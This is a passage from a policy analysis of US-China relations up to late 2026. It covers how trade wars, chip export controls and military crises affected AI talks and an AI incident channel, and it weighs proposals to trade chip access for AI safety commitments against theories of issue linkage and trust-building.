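| Arms control consultations, July 2024 | Arms sales to Taiwan | Not before Biden left office | |

The harm done by the gaps is harder to measure. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. But the increase began in 2021, while the maritime meetings were still taking place, so the meetings had not prevented it. The Pentagon later reported that Chinese pilots had behaved less dangerously since late 2023, before the meetings resumed. The most likely explanation is that, around the time of the California summit, Xi or his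 generals told the pilots to be more careful. If so, the leaders' decision improved safety more than the channel did, and keeping the channel open through 2022 might have changed little.

### February 2023: the balloon

In late January 2023, a Chinese high-altitude balloon drifted across the United States. On 3 February, the Chinese Foreign Ministry expressed regret and said that the balloon was a civilian airship used mainly for weather research and that the wind had blown it off course. The same day, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing he was about to begin.

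An American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February. The Pentagon said it immediately requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. China's Defence Ministry confirmed the refusal, saying the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

The 2023 Chinese balloon incident is probably the closest precedent for the AI incident channel. China quickly said that the balloon had entered American airspace by accident, but the United States suspected a deliberate act because it had concluded that the balloon carried surveillance equipment. In June the Pentagon said it had assessed that the balloon did not collect intelligence while crossing the country. China's explanation may therefore have been partly true, but Washington could not check it in time and had many reasons to doubt it.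 A Chinese official who received a call about runaway American AI agents would have much the same difficulty deciding whether to believe the American explanation.

China refused the call in February even though the two defence ministries had had a direct telephone link since 2008. Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior adviser on Asia, had complained in 2021 that when Americans tried a hotline to Beijing, it rang for hours in an empty room. American officials tend to think a hotline matters most in a crisis. In its statement, the Chinese ministry treated a call as conditional on the other side's behaviour, much as Wang Yi had treated climate cooperation when he spoke to Kerry.

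Diplomats kept talking after the shootdown. Blinken met Wang in Munich two weeks later and went to Beijing in June, where he asked for the military channels to reopen. The Chinese refused. By then they also objected to the sanctions Washington had kept on Li Shangfu, who had replaced Wei as defence minister. Xi did not agree to resume the military talks until five months later, so better diplomatic relations did not restore them automatically.

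### July 2024: arms control and the AI statement

In November 2023 American and Chinese officials held their first consultations on nuclear arms control in almost five years, but no second round followed. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that China had suspended discussion of a second round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. He said that China was still willing to talk about arms control, but that Washington had to respect China's core interests and create the necessary conditions. The State Department replied that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while China and the United States had other disputes.

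Beijing lost little from the suspension of the talks because it had little enthusiasm for them. It does not want to explain its plans for more nuclear weapons, and American officials had already complained that China had not responded seriously to their proposals, which included notifying each other of missile launches.

Other channels opened in the same months. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met General Zhang Youxia, one of China's most senior officers, in Beijing in August. In September the regional commanders held the call that Beijing had cancelled two years earlier. On 16 November, four months after the suspension, Biden and Xi made their Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

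Beijing had agreed to a statement about AI and nuclear weapons while refusing to discuss nuclear weapons in general. This is the best evidence from before 2026 that an AI understanding can be separated from other disputes, including one over Taiwan. But the leaders could settle the statement themselves, and it needed no inspectors or regular meetings. The nuclear consultations depended on officials continuing to meet and answer questions, and Beijing could stop them with one announcement. It could do the same to an AI agreement that relied on experts meeting every few months.

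Trade disputes had interrupted cooperation less. The two delegations still met in Geneva to discuss AI on 14 May 2024, the day the Biden administration announced that it would raise tariffs on Chinese electric cars to 100%. On 2 December, two weeks after the Lima statement, Washington issued chip rules that Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes as aimed at the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. According to GZERO Media's *Biden tightens China's access to chips one last time*, Beijing retaliated the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and weapons. Neither side retracted what it had said in Lima.

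### The trade war and the truce

Relations got much worse in 2025. Trump and Xi raised tariffs on each other's goods until the American rate reached 145%, and China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need. Yet American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai under the maritime agreement on 2 and 3 April, as Trump was announcing his global tariffs.

The last escalation began in September 2025, when the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China responded in October with much wider controls on rare earth exports, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and said there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi. They still met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed on a truce. Each side paused its latest measures for a year, and China also suspended its minerals ban.

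The truce eased chip restrictions somewhat. In January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted a more flexible licensing policy for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. The AI talks then developed within the trade relationship. He Lifeng and Bessent held the first session during their trade consultations in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the economic agenda at some length and gives AI one sentence at the end. Later that week the presidents approved the AI dialogue and incident channel at a summit that also produced a plan to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Their governments also extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027.

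This connection to trade is the main evidence that the thaw helped. The two-year gap in official AI talks spanned the whole trade war and ended only after the truce took effect.

The two governments agreed to hold AI talks six months into the truce and a month after Mythos appeared, so the truce may not have been enough without alarm about AI. Or perhaps the truce had to settle first, and the Beijing summit was the natural occasion to announce something new. This one case cannot separate the two causes, because the truce was already in place when Mythos appeared. Whether the governments would cooperate if they were equally alarmed during a trade war would be much stronger evidence.

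The thaw was not smooth. On 31 May, two weeks after the Beijing summit, the Commerce Department told exporters that they needed licences to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' units abroad. An industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips might have gone to such units without licences, according to investingLive (2026). In July Washington imposed a 12.5% tariff over forced labour. Beijing condemned the tariff but held off on retaliation, according to *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs* (Xu, 2026). Beijing also rejected American claims that Chinese companies had trained AI models on American ones. The September talks still went ahead after the licence notice and the tariff.

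Putting AI under the trade negotiators may make the AI talks more durable than they appear. These officials kept meeting during the 2025 trade war, in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur, because both governments wanted relief from the damage. The military channels have no similar record of meeting through a dispute. However, AI is a minor item on the trade negotiators' agenda. If He and Bessent had little time to save the truce, they would probably spend it on tariffs and minerals.

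### The chip rule of 16 November

The Commerce Department issued its new chip rule three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences, with some exceptions, for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

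The new US chip controls were a serious setback for China's AI industry. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented computing power abroad makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply for AI, and smuggled chips another fifth. Tencent's president said the company would train its models more slowly. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek are in more danger because they have no other business to support them and must keep releasing models to raise money.

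Beijing protested the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of going against the two sides' common understandings. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Yet Xi greeted Trump at the airport on 18 November, the first time he had done so for a foreign leader. The two men discussed AI on 19 November, the day the rule took effect.

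American officials had compartmentalised too. According to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, the Commerce Department said it had acted at the direction of the National Security Council and of the Treasury, which leads the AI talks. Days after his department helped produce the rule, Treasury Secretary Bessent sat beside Trump in Shenzhen, and the Chinese received him.

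The military channels kept operating that same week. Chinese and American officers met under the maritime agreement in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and settled the topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A working group on crisis communication had met in Washington at the start of the month. Beijing cancelled the maritime agreement's meetings over Pelosi's visit in 2022 but attended them during the tariff shock of April 2025 and the chip dispute of November 2026. Relations were hardly better in April 2025 than in August 2022, so the subject of the dispute seems to have mattered more than how bad relations were.

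Xi had met American presidents soon after new chip controls before. Washington introduced its first sweeping controls in October 2022, five weeks before the Bali meeting, and tightened them in October 2023, four weeks before the California meeting. Both meetings went ahead and revived suspended talks. November 2026 fits that pattern, so it provides less new evidence than it appears to. It shows again that Beijing does not cancel summits over chips, but not what Beijing would do to the AI talks if Washington announced a very large arms sale to Taiwan.

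Xi also had reasons to go ahead with the meeting that had little to do with AI. He was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit, and refusing to see his most important guest would have embarrassed him. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing blamed the new controls on divisions inside the administration and saw Trump as its best hope of stopping more. "Trump is Xi's best option," she said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If she is right, Xi kept the meeting partly to fight the chip controls, and the AI discussion went ahead because it was part of a meeting he needed.

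The contrast with December 2024 supports this. Beijing retaliated within a day then, when Biden was about to leave office. An analyst told GZERO Media that the Chinese were frustrated by their lack of channels to the incoming Trump team and wanted the team's attention. In November 2026 Beijing only threatened to retaliate, when it could appeal to the president and risked losing a truce. So the thaw may have protected the AI talks from the chip dispute. Advocates of narrow cooperation can point out that the talks continued despite a serious quarrel, but there is no example yet of them continuing without a truce.

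### Since the Shenzhen summit

Beijing soon passed up an easy chance to retaliate. Its suspension of the minerals ban was due to end on 27 November, and letting it lapse would have been a fitting reply to the new chip controls, since the ban had begun as an answer to earlier ones. On 24 November, the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension to 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had kept its general licensing system and its ban on sales to the American military. China thus kept the threat and moved its deadline to just after the truce's own deadline. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reported that, the day before the extension, Trump had helped restore Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of chip controls, as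 head of Nvidia after Huang resigned earlier that month.

On 25 November Washington proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, arguing that China had built too many factories, and said the rate could double if trade talks collapsed. The New Indian Express' *China says reserves right to take 'measures' after new US tariffs* reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the 20% was within the two sides' understanding. China's Commerce Ministry reserved the right to respond. In Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat*, Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said Washington wanted leverage to secure shipments of minerals and purchases of farm goods, and did not mention AI safety as an aim.

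Two more disputes followed on 30 November. China announced export controls on some robots, their joints and the software that runs them, to take effect on 29 December. The Ukrainian news site 24tv notes that the announcement came two weeks after the chip rule and may be a response to it, though Beijing cited national security and did not describe the controls as a response. Washington had restricted foreign robots in July. Also on 30 November, American agencies warned companies that new Chinese laws could punish them for obeying US sanctions and export controls. Khaama Press' *US warns firms on China risks as South Asia watches* (2026) reports that a State Department official said the timing had nothing to do with the leaders' meetings.

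If the robot controls are retaliation, Beijing has again responded to a technology restriction with one of its own rather than by suspending security talks. It has not publicly suspended the AI dialogue or the incident channel.

Taiwan's United Daily News reported before the meeting that the two governments had confirmed a session of the dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade consultations. That date fell two days after the tariff announcement. As of early December, neither government appears to have said whether the session took place. If officials met and discussed testing models that day, they separated AI from trade better than the presidents did in Shenzhen, because no summit depended on it. If one side called the session off, the chip rule or the tariffs may have done damage that the friendly tone in Shenzhen hid. The session may also have been postponed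 for ordinary reasons.

Cooperation will soon face harder tests. If Trump and Xi do not extend the truce at the Miami summit or soon afterwards, American tariff relief and China's pause on its wider rare earth controls will both end on 10 January, and the minerals ban could return on 27 January. The full effect of the chip rule should not arrive until mid-February, because data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to get licences.

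Congress may add to the pressure. Democrats won control of Congress in November's elections, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that they were signalling a push for stricter chip controls when the new session begins in January. Even if Trump stays friendly with Xi, he could have to sign or enforce laws that Beijing resents. Extending the truce would make the AI talks more likely to continue, but it would also delay any test of whether they can continue without one.

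## Whether chips and trade should be part of an AI deal

Trump administration officials say chip export controls are not up for negotiation in the AI talks. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects Chinese officials to raise them anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also told The Wire China in 2025 that strong controls "should not be up for negotiation".

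Washington has bargained with its export controls before, however. In the truce of October 2025, it suspended an expansion of its export blacklist while China suspended its wider limits on rare earths. "Chips for safety" would be a similar trade, in which the United States would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety rather than on rare earths.

### How linking issues helps and hurts

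Most well-known attempts at issue linkage seem to come from countries that want to use their strength in one area as leverage in another. Tollison and Willett (1979) added a friendlier reason for linkage in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*. Two countries can exchange concessions much as people exchange goods, and both gain if each values what it gets more than what it gives up.

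The invented numbers below show how this could work for AI, and how it could fail.

| Illustrative agreement | Value to the US | Value to China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US eases chip controls | −3 | +6 | The US refuses |
| China stops releasing its most capable models openly | +7 | −3 | China refuses |
| Both of these together | +4 | +3 | Both accept |
| Incident reporting | +2 | +2 | Both accept |
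| Incident reporting tied to easier chip controls | −1 | +8 | The US refuses |

Neither government would make its concession without getting something in return, but both gain from the exchange. Incident reporting needs no such exchange because both sides already want it. If Beijing also insists on chips, Washington refuses and neither side gets the agreement. Beijing could save the deal by asking for fewer chips, but it might hold out because it does not know how many Washington would give.

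Linking trade to a safety agreement can also discourage cheating. Suppose a country would gain 3 by breaking the agreement and lose 2 when the agreement collapsed. It would cheat even if it were sure the other side would find out. If the collapse also ended trade worth 4 to the country, it would lose 6 in total, which is more than it would gain by cheating.

But linking the two agreements makes the safety agreement depend on the trade agreement. If the safety agreement alone has a 90% chance of lasting a year and the trade agreement a 70% chance, and the failure of either ends both, the safety agreement's chance falls to 63%, assuming the two risks are independent. A Taiwan crisis could threaten both agreements at once, so linking them might lower the safety agreement's chance by less than this.

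Economists have found no general rule about which effect is stronger. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) models countries that trade with one another and share pollution. In the model, requiring them to settle both issues in one agreement makes cooperation easier in some cases but not others. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) point out in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that even the early advocates of linkage stressed that it makes negotiating more costly.

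In *Why Collaborate?* (1980), the political scientist Ernst Haas distinguished tactical linkage, in which a negotiator joins unrelated issues to win a concession, from substantive linkage, in which the parties come to believe that the issues belong together. Selling chips in return for a promise to test models would be mostly tactical, whereas selling them on condition that inspectors can check how the chips are used would be substantive, because developers need chips to build dangerous models. A substantive condition should last longer, because officials could still defend it after they had forgotten the original bargain.

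*Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), by Paul Poast, another political scientist, tested linkage on European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. Poast collected data on failed negotiations too, because signed treaties alone cannot show whether linkage helps. He then compared talks in which one side offered trade concessions with otherwise similar talks in which nobody did. The offers substantially raised the chance of an agreement.

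Poast also studied buffer states, which lie between two rivals and have trouble finding reliable allies. Those whose alliances included trade provisions avoided invasion and occupation more often than those whose alliances did not. This is some evidence that linkage can help agreements last as well as help governments reach them. However, the governments Poast studied were negotiating to fight on the same side. The United States and China would be negotiating over a technology that each might use against the other, so an offer of trade could give the rival more military power.

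### Mallaby's exchange

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in January 2023. He changed his mind after visiting China in March 2026. He had about 30 conversations about AI there in eight days and found that people brought up safety before he did. He told The Wire China that the United States shouldn't give up the controls unilaterally. But he thought removing or loosening them was "a trade worth considering" if it got China to join an agreement to keep powerful AI from criminals and terrorists.

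Under Mallaby's plan, both governments would review models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would let developers release the most powerful ones openly. He thinks other countries would have to go along, because none can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology.

He compares this to the Cold War, when deterrence kept the superpowers from fighting and the Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. He thinks Washington is so worried about its lead over China that it neglects the danger from everyone else. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, he said he was happy for America to stay ahead but cared more about stopping a Chinese company from releasing an open model as capable as Mythos.

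Mallaby suggested that slightly stronger Chinese AI might make war less likely, since atomic bombs have been used in war only when one country had them. That is a single case, and nuclear deterrence worked partly because each superpower knew the other could retaliate. A government would find it harder with AI than with nuclear weapons to prove what it could do in a war without revealing how to defend against it.

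He is less sure that China would agree. His Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but going faster. Jack Goldsmith also told him that unacceptable uses of AI would be hard to define in a treaty.

Beijing might also restrict its best models without being offered chips. Mallaby expects that once Chinese companies have something like Mythos, the government will want to keep it from destabilising China's own networks. The United States would then be giving up chips for something it would have got anyway. Mallaby answers that China might restrict such models at home while letting companies export open versions, which could disrupt Western networks. But those versions would be hard to keep out of China, because anyone with a copy could bring it back.

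Singer rejects trading chips for safety cooperation. He says Washington also rejected this in 2024, when the Chinese delegation in Geneva mainly wanted the chip controls lifted. Sheehan objects that safety work done as a concession would be half-hearted. That objection applies well to testing but less to Mallaby's plan, because anyone can see whether a company has put its newest model online, and a reluctant government can forbid that as effectively as a willing one.

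A more serious problem is that offering China more chips would help its companies build more capable models. The United States would then be relying on China's promise to withhold models that American chips had helped create.

### Whether the controls work

Mallaby thinks the controls slow China "a bit", and in May he estimated that China was six months behind. McGuire put the gap at eight months and thought stricter controls could more than double it. Asia Society says the gap narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its rules.

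These estimates differ too much to settle the argument, and even an exact figure for the gap would not settle it. A narrow gap could mean that chips matter little or that the controls leaked. The Institute for Progress estimates that China was getting close to half its AI computing power from chips that its companies rented abroad or smugglers brought in. A narrow gap also does not show where China would be if it could have bought as many chips as it wanted.

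Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) argues that China no longer needs American chips. DeepSeek designed its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips, and Huawei says that by stacking chips it will match the performance of an advanced TSMC design by 2031. Brookings accepts that a shortage of computing power has left Chinese models months behind, but thinks this matters little to most businesses, which can use cheaper models that are good enough. This argument is reasonable for commerce but applies less well to cyberattacks, where a few months' lead could let one side find weaknesses the other does not yet know about.

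Bessent sees it differently, and said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* cites smuggling as evidence that Chinese companies still depend on American chips, even as China spends heavily on its own. Both can be true, since China can badly need American chips while it works to replace them.

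November's rule is a better test because it targeted the rented computing power. Investors expected it to hurt, and the Hang Seng Tech Index fell 13% in two weeks, led by Alibaba, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, cites a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and distillation were slowing Chinese progress within weeks.

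It is too early to put much weight on this, because the scandal at Nvidia was also dragging down technology shares and the rule will not take full effect until mid-February. The same column argues that letting Chinese developers rent American chips abroad kept business away from Chinese chipmakers. If so, the rule could slow Chinese AI in 2027 and strengthen Huawei after that.

The controls have probably slowed China without stopping it, and they could slow it more if Washington enforced them strictly. How long the effect would last depends on how quickly Chinese factories catch up.

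Easing chip controls as part of a deal makes sense only if China gains more from the chips than American security loses from their sale, so neither effective nor ineffective controls make a deal easier by themselves. If the controls do little, easing them does the United States little harm, but China gains little too. In the illustrative example, if easier controls were worth only 2 to China instead of 6, China would lose 1 from the exchange and refuse. If the controls worked so well that the harm to the United States from easing them was 8 instead of 3, the United States would lose 1 and refuse. An exchange is more likely to make sense for chips that help Chinese businesses run ordinary AI services than for those that help the army or train frontier models, but the same chip can often do all of these.

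### What Beijing would accept as payment

Beijing's recent behaviour suggests that it values chip sales less than it once did. Brookings traces this change partly to the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. Chinese companies had bought hundreds of thousands of them by the time Washington banned their sale in April 2025. Washington reversed the ban in July, but Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chips. Beijing treated the more powerful H200 the same way, and in November Bessent still described a "paucity of orders".

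Chinese officials had learned that Washington could change the rules whenever a Chinese company did well with an American chip. They also wanted to give Chinese chipmakers time to improve. Brookings compares this to China's treatment of foreign payment cards in the early 2000s, when it kept Visa and Mastercard out of the domestic market while China UnionPay built a competitive network. Shops put up with worse service for years, but UnionPay caught up.

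Chinese AI companies still want more American chips, so Beijing might change its mind if Washington made a credible offer of better ones. But according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump's most recent hint, given to Fox News, was only that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. By then he will have left office or be about to leave.

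Chip-making equipment would probably be worth more to Beijing than chips, since it would help China make its own supply. It would also be a bigger concession for the United States, because China could keep making chips after breaking the deal.

The United States would give up less by promising not to tighten the controls further. Alicia Garcia Herrero of Natixis said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". A freeze would leave the existing rules in place while giving Beijing something it wants now. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing is waiting to see how Washington enforces the November rule, and that Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. The two governments could also bargain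 over how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

However, Trump may not be able to deliver a freeze. GZERO Media expected Congress to add more export controls to its annual defence bill, probably in December. If Congress writes the controls into law, no president can trade them away alone, and Beijing would have less reason to make concessions in return for Trump's promise.

Washington could also trade its concessions for something other than AI safety. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls, but says a middle path is more likely. On that path, Trump might ease some rules in exchange for minerals or farm purchases, leaving him less to offer for safety.

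### Keeping the controls until there is a treaty

Some people who want both countries to limit AI think the United States should keep its chip controls until a treaty is ready. They argue that China will accept limits only if it expects to lose an unrestricted race, and that letting it catch up first would give it less reason to stop. They would ease the controls as part of the treaty, just as a country gives up its weapons under a disarmament agreement and not before one.

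Salib (2026), one of the two scholars who proposed a joint US-China laboratory, argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that any deal has to be mutual because China will never agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. He also thinks the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal.

McGuire also wants more pressure, but he would trade limits on American AI for limits on Chinese AI, rather than offering China chips. He thinks loosening the controls and hoping for good behaviour would gamble American security on China's goodwill.

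How much a threat can achieve depends partly on the demand that comes with it. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade, uses a framework from the political scientist William Norris, which holds that economic pressure works best when the target needs the trade more than the country applying the pressure does, cannot easily buy the same thing elsewhere, and faces a demand small enough to accept. Andrade argues that American tariffs and export controls have met none of these conditions.

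Advanced chips give the US more leverage than most goods, since China cannot yet make enough good ones. But China can respond with its own controls on rare earths, and it gets better at making chips every year. The bigger difficulty is how much the US would be asking for. Beijing might accept a rule against releasing dangerous models openly to keep its access to chips, but it is unlikely to accept permanent inferiority in AI, however many chips it is offered.

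The controls can also serve as leverage only if Washington wants a treaty. Biden did not impose them to win a joint pause, and Trump says he will not slow AI development. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the controls would stay whatever they did on safety. To use the controls as leverage, the United States would have to tell Beijing what would end them and be believed, and each new restriction makes Chinese officials less likely to believe that Washington would lift the rest. Supporters of the controls reply that the damage to trust happened years ago and that easing the controls now would not repair it. Easing them might repair some of the damage, but the H20 episode shows that a concession made after a reversal does not restore confidence quickly.

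### Whether trade creates trust

More trade could improve safety indirectly if it slowly made the two countries trust each other, but Charles Kupchan of Georgetown University doubts that it would. In *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), he studied cases from the thirteenth century onwards in which rivals made a lasting peace, or tried to and failed. He found that reconciliation usually begins when one state makes a concession to show that it means no harm. If the other responds in kind, both get used to restraining themselves, and their societies and economies grow closer only after that. Finally, each changes the way it talks about the other.

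His main example is Britain and the United States. In the 1890s Britain gave way in a dispute over Venezuela's border and later accepted American control of a canal across Central America. Within about a decade, war between them had become hard to imagine. They had traded heavily for much of the nineteenth century while still seeing each other as possible enemies, so trade alone had not made them friends.

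*Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010), by Håvard Hegre, John Oneal and Bruce Russett, reached a more hopeful conclusion about trade. It responded to two statistical studies which had found that conflict reduces trade but trade does not reduce conflict. Hegre and his colleagues argued that these studies had not properly accounted for countries' size and distance from each other, since large countries and close neighbours tend both to trade more and to quarrel more. After accounting for both, they found that conflict reduced trade and that trade also made military disputes less likely.

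The two findings can be reconciled because they concern different outcomes. Hegre, Oneal and Russett measured whether countries avoided military disputes, while Kupchan asked whether they stopped thinking of each other as enemies. Trade can make a fight too expensive even if it doesn't make either side trust the other.

That fits the United States and China fairly well. Trade between them grew enormously after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but relations later got much worse, and trade then declined too. China Focus notes that China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, as companies bought more from countries such as Vietnam and Mexico. Yet both governments had so much to lose in 2025 that their trade officials kept meeting throughout the tariff war.

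Expectations about future trade may matter as much as the amount of trade. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that dependence encourages peace when a country expects trade to continue, but can make it more aggressive when it expects to lose access to something vital. China's experience with American chips is close to the second case. Selling China more chips would do little to reassure it if it expected another ban.

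Broader trade is unlikely to persuade Beijing to admit inspectors to its data centres, but it could give both governments more reason to keep an agreement they had already made.

### What chips could buy

The most plausible promise the United States could get from China in exchange for chips is not to openly release models above an agreed level of danger. The United States would see a violation at once, and China could comply without caring about AI safety. But nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it, just as the United States could not recover chips it had sold. Selling the chips in instalments would limit what each side could lose, though one forbidden release might still do a great deal of harm. The two governments would also need a shared way to measure danger, which they do not have.

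Trading chips might also make some monitoring possible. Washington could allow sales only to data centres that let inspectors confirm where the chips were and whether anyone was using them to train a forbidden model. Inspectors would learn little about Huawei's chips or those already in China, and Chinese officials might refuse because they worried about tampering. Still, a small arrangement would give both governments practice at inspections before they tried something larger.

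Chips and trade concessions are a poor way to get incident reporting. Washington could use them to secure a reporting deadline and a named office, but not honesty about an accident that embarrassed China. If Chinese officials thought that admitting to a runaway AI system might end their chip supply, they would have a new reason to keep quiet. American officials would have a similar reason if Beijing could threaten their supply of minerals. Each side will report promptly only if it fears being misunderstood by the other more than it fears embarrassment.

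Good testing and research on controlling AI also depend on people wanting to find problems, for the reason Sheehan gives. Human control of weapons is similar because outsiders can hardly check it. In these areas, a trade could at most get the right people to meet.

Offering China more chips would not be enough to secure a limit on frontier training or a shared pause. China would be giving up its chance to catch up, and the extra chips would make it easier to break the agreement in secret. China would want the United States to stop too, and Washington would accept that only if it feared the technology enough. Looser chip controls could make such a deal fairer to China, especially if inspectors could monitor the new chips, but both governments would first have to want the limit.

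## Whether talks and scientific contact build wider trust

Some people take a position between narrow security cooperation and broad engagement. They would start with small technical exchanges that both governments can accept now and expect these to make larger agreements possible later. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, argues that Washington should get to know Chinese AI safety experts now because cooperation in a future emergency might depend on it. Early contact could be as modest as meeting regularly and restating what both sides already agree on.

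Sheehan, who wants confidence in the other side's competence rather than trust in its intentions, would value such meetings even if they led to nothing more. People who favour a step-by-step approach also claim that small exchanges tend to grow.

### How small steps could widen

The British scholar David Mitrany argued in *A Working Peace System* (1943) that governments should build peace around practical jobs that no country can do well alone, such as controlling disease or running air routes. Experts would run each job through its own international agency. As people came to rely on these services, governments would hand over more jobs, and a war would disrupt more of what everyone needed. Mitrany's method begins as compartmentalisation, because he wanted to keep politics away from the experts, but it ends in rapprochement if it works.

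In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), Ernst Haas looked for this process in six Western European countries that had put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The arrangement worked badly while each country kept its own rules in related areas such as transport, so businesses, unions and officials pressed for common rules there too. Haas called this spillover. It comes from practical need and organised pressure, so it does not require people to like each other. But it can stop. In 1965 France boycotted the European Community's meetings to resist more collective decision-making, and in the 1970s Haas judged theories like his own to be obsolescent.

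An AI incident channel could create some pressure of this kind. To report accidents, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as a serious one, which would require comparing how they measure danger. However, Haas's six countries were not rivals, and they had a common authority that could make its own decisions, which the United States and China neither have nor want.

Scientific cooperation between the United States and China is a discouraging example. The two governments signed a science and technology agreement in 1979, and joint research under it helped show that folic acid prevents a serious birth defect. Yet forty-five years of cooperation did not keep relations from getting worse. When the governments renewed the agreement in December 2024, they narrowed it to basic research, and Washington said it would not support work on critical and emerging technologies. Distrust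 had spread to science, much as Wang Yi said it would spread to climate cooperation.

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a different method in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One government announces a small, friendly step in advance, carries it out on schedule whatever its rival says, and invites a response without demanding one. The step must be easy for the rival to see and small enough that the first government is not left exposed if the rival doesn't respond. If the rival does respond, the next step can be bigger. Kupchan's account of how enemies reconcile begins with a similar concession.

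The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought President Kennedy had tested this idea in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech, Khrushchev said he would stop building strategic bombers, and the hotline agreement and the test ban followed within two months. But the Americans had just finished a large series of tests, so they gave up little by pausing, and the two governments were already discussing both agreements. Osgood's method also failed at least once, when Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and waited a year and a half for the United States to do the same, but Reagan kept testing.

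In AI, Osgood's method would suit publishing safety research or disclosing an accident, because the rival can see at once that the step is real. It would work much less well for a pause in training, because neither country could see whether the other had paused.

### Arms control experts and the Soviet Union

Experts can also carry ideas between governments. In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced nuclear arms control to a fairly small group of American strategists and scientists, including Schelling, who developed its theory around 1960. Adler called them an epistemic community, meaning specialists who share an understanding of how a problem works and what to do about it. Some of them joined or advised the Kennedy administration, which turned their theories into American policy. The group also explained its theories to Soviet scientists and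 officials, and Adler argued that both governments eventually built those theories into the ABM Treaty of 1972.

Many of those conversations took place at the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957 onwards. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, American scientists argued that defending cities against missiles could be dangerous because it would push the other side to build more missiles. Their Soviet colleagues were sceptical, as was the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, when the American defence secretary made the same argument to him in 1967. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences that was based on this argument.

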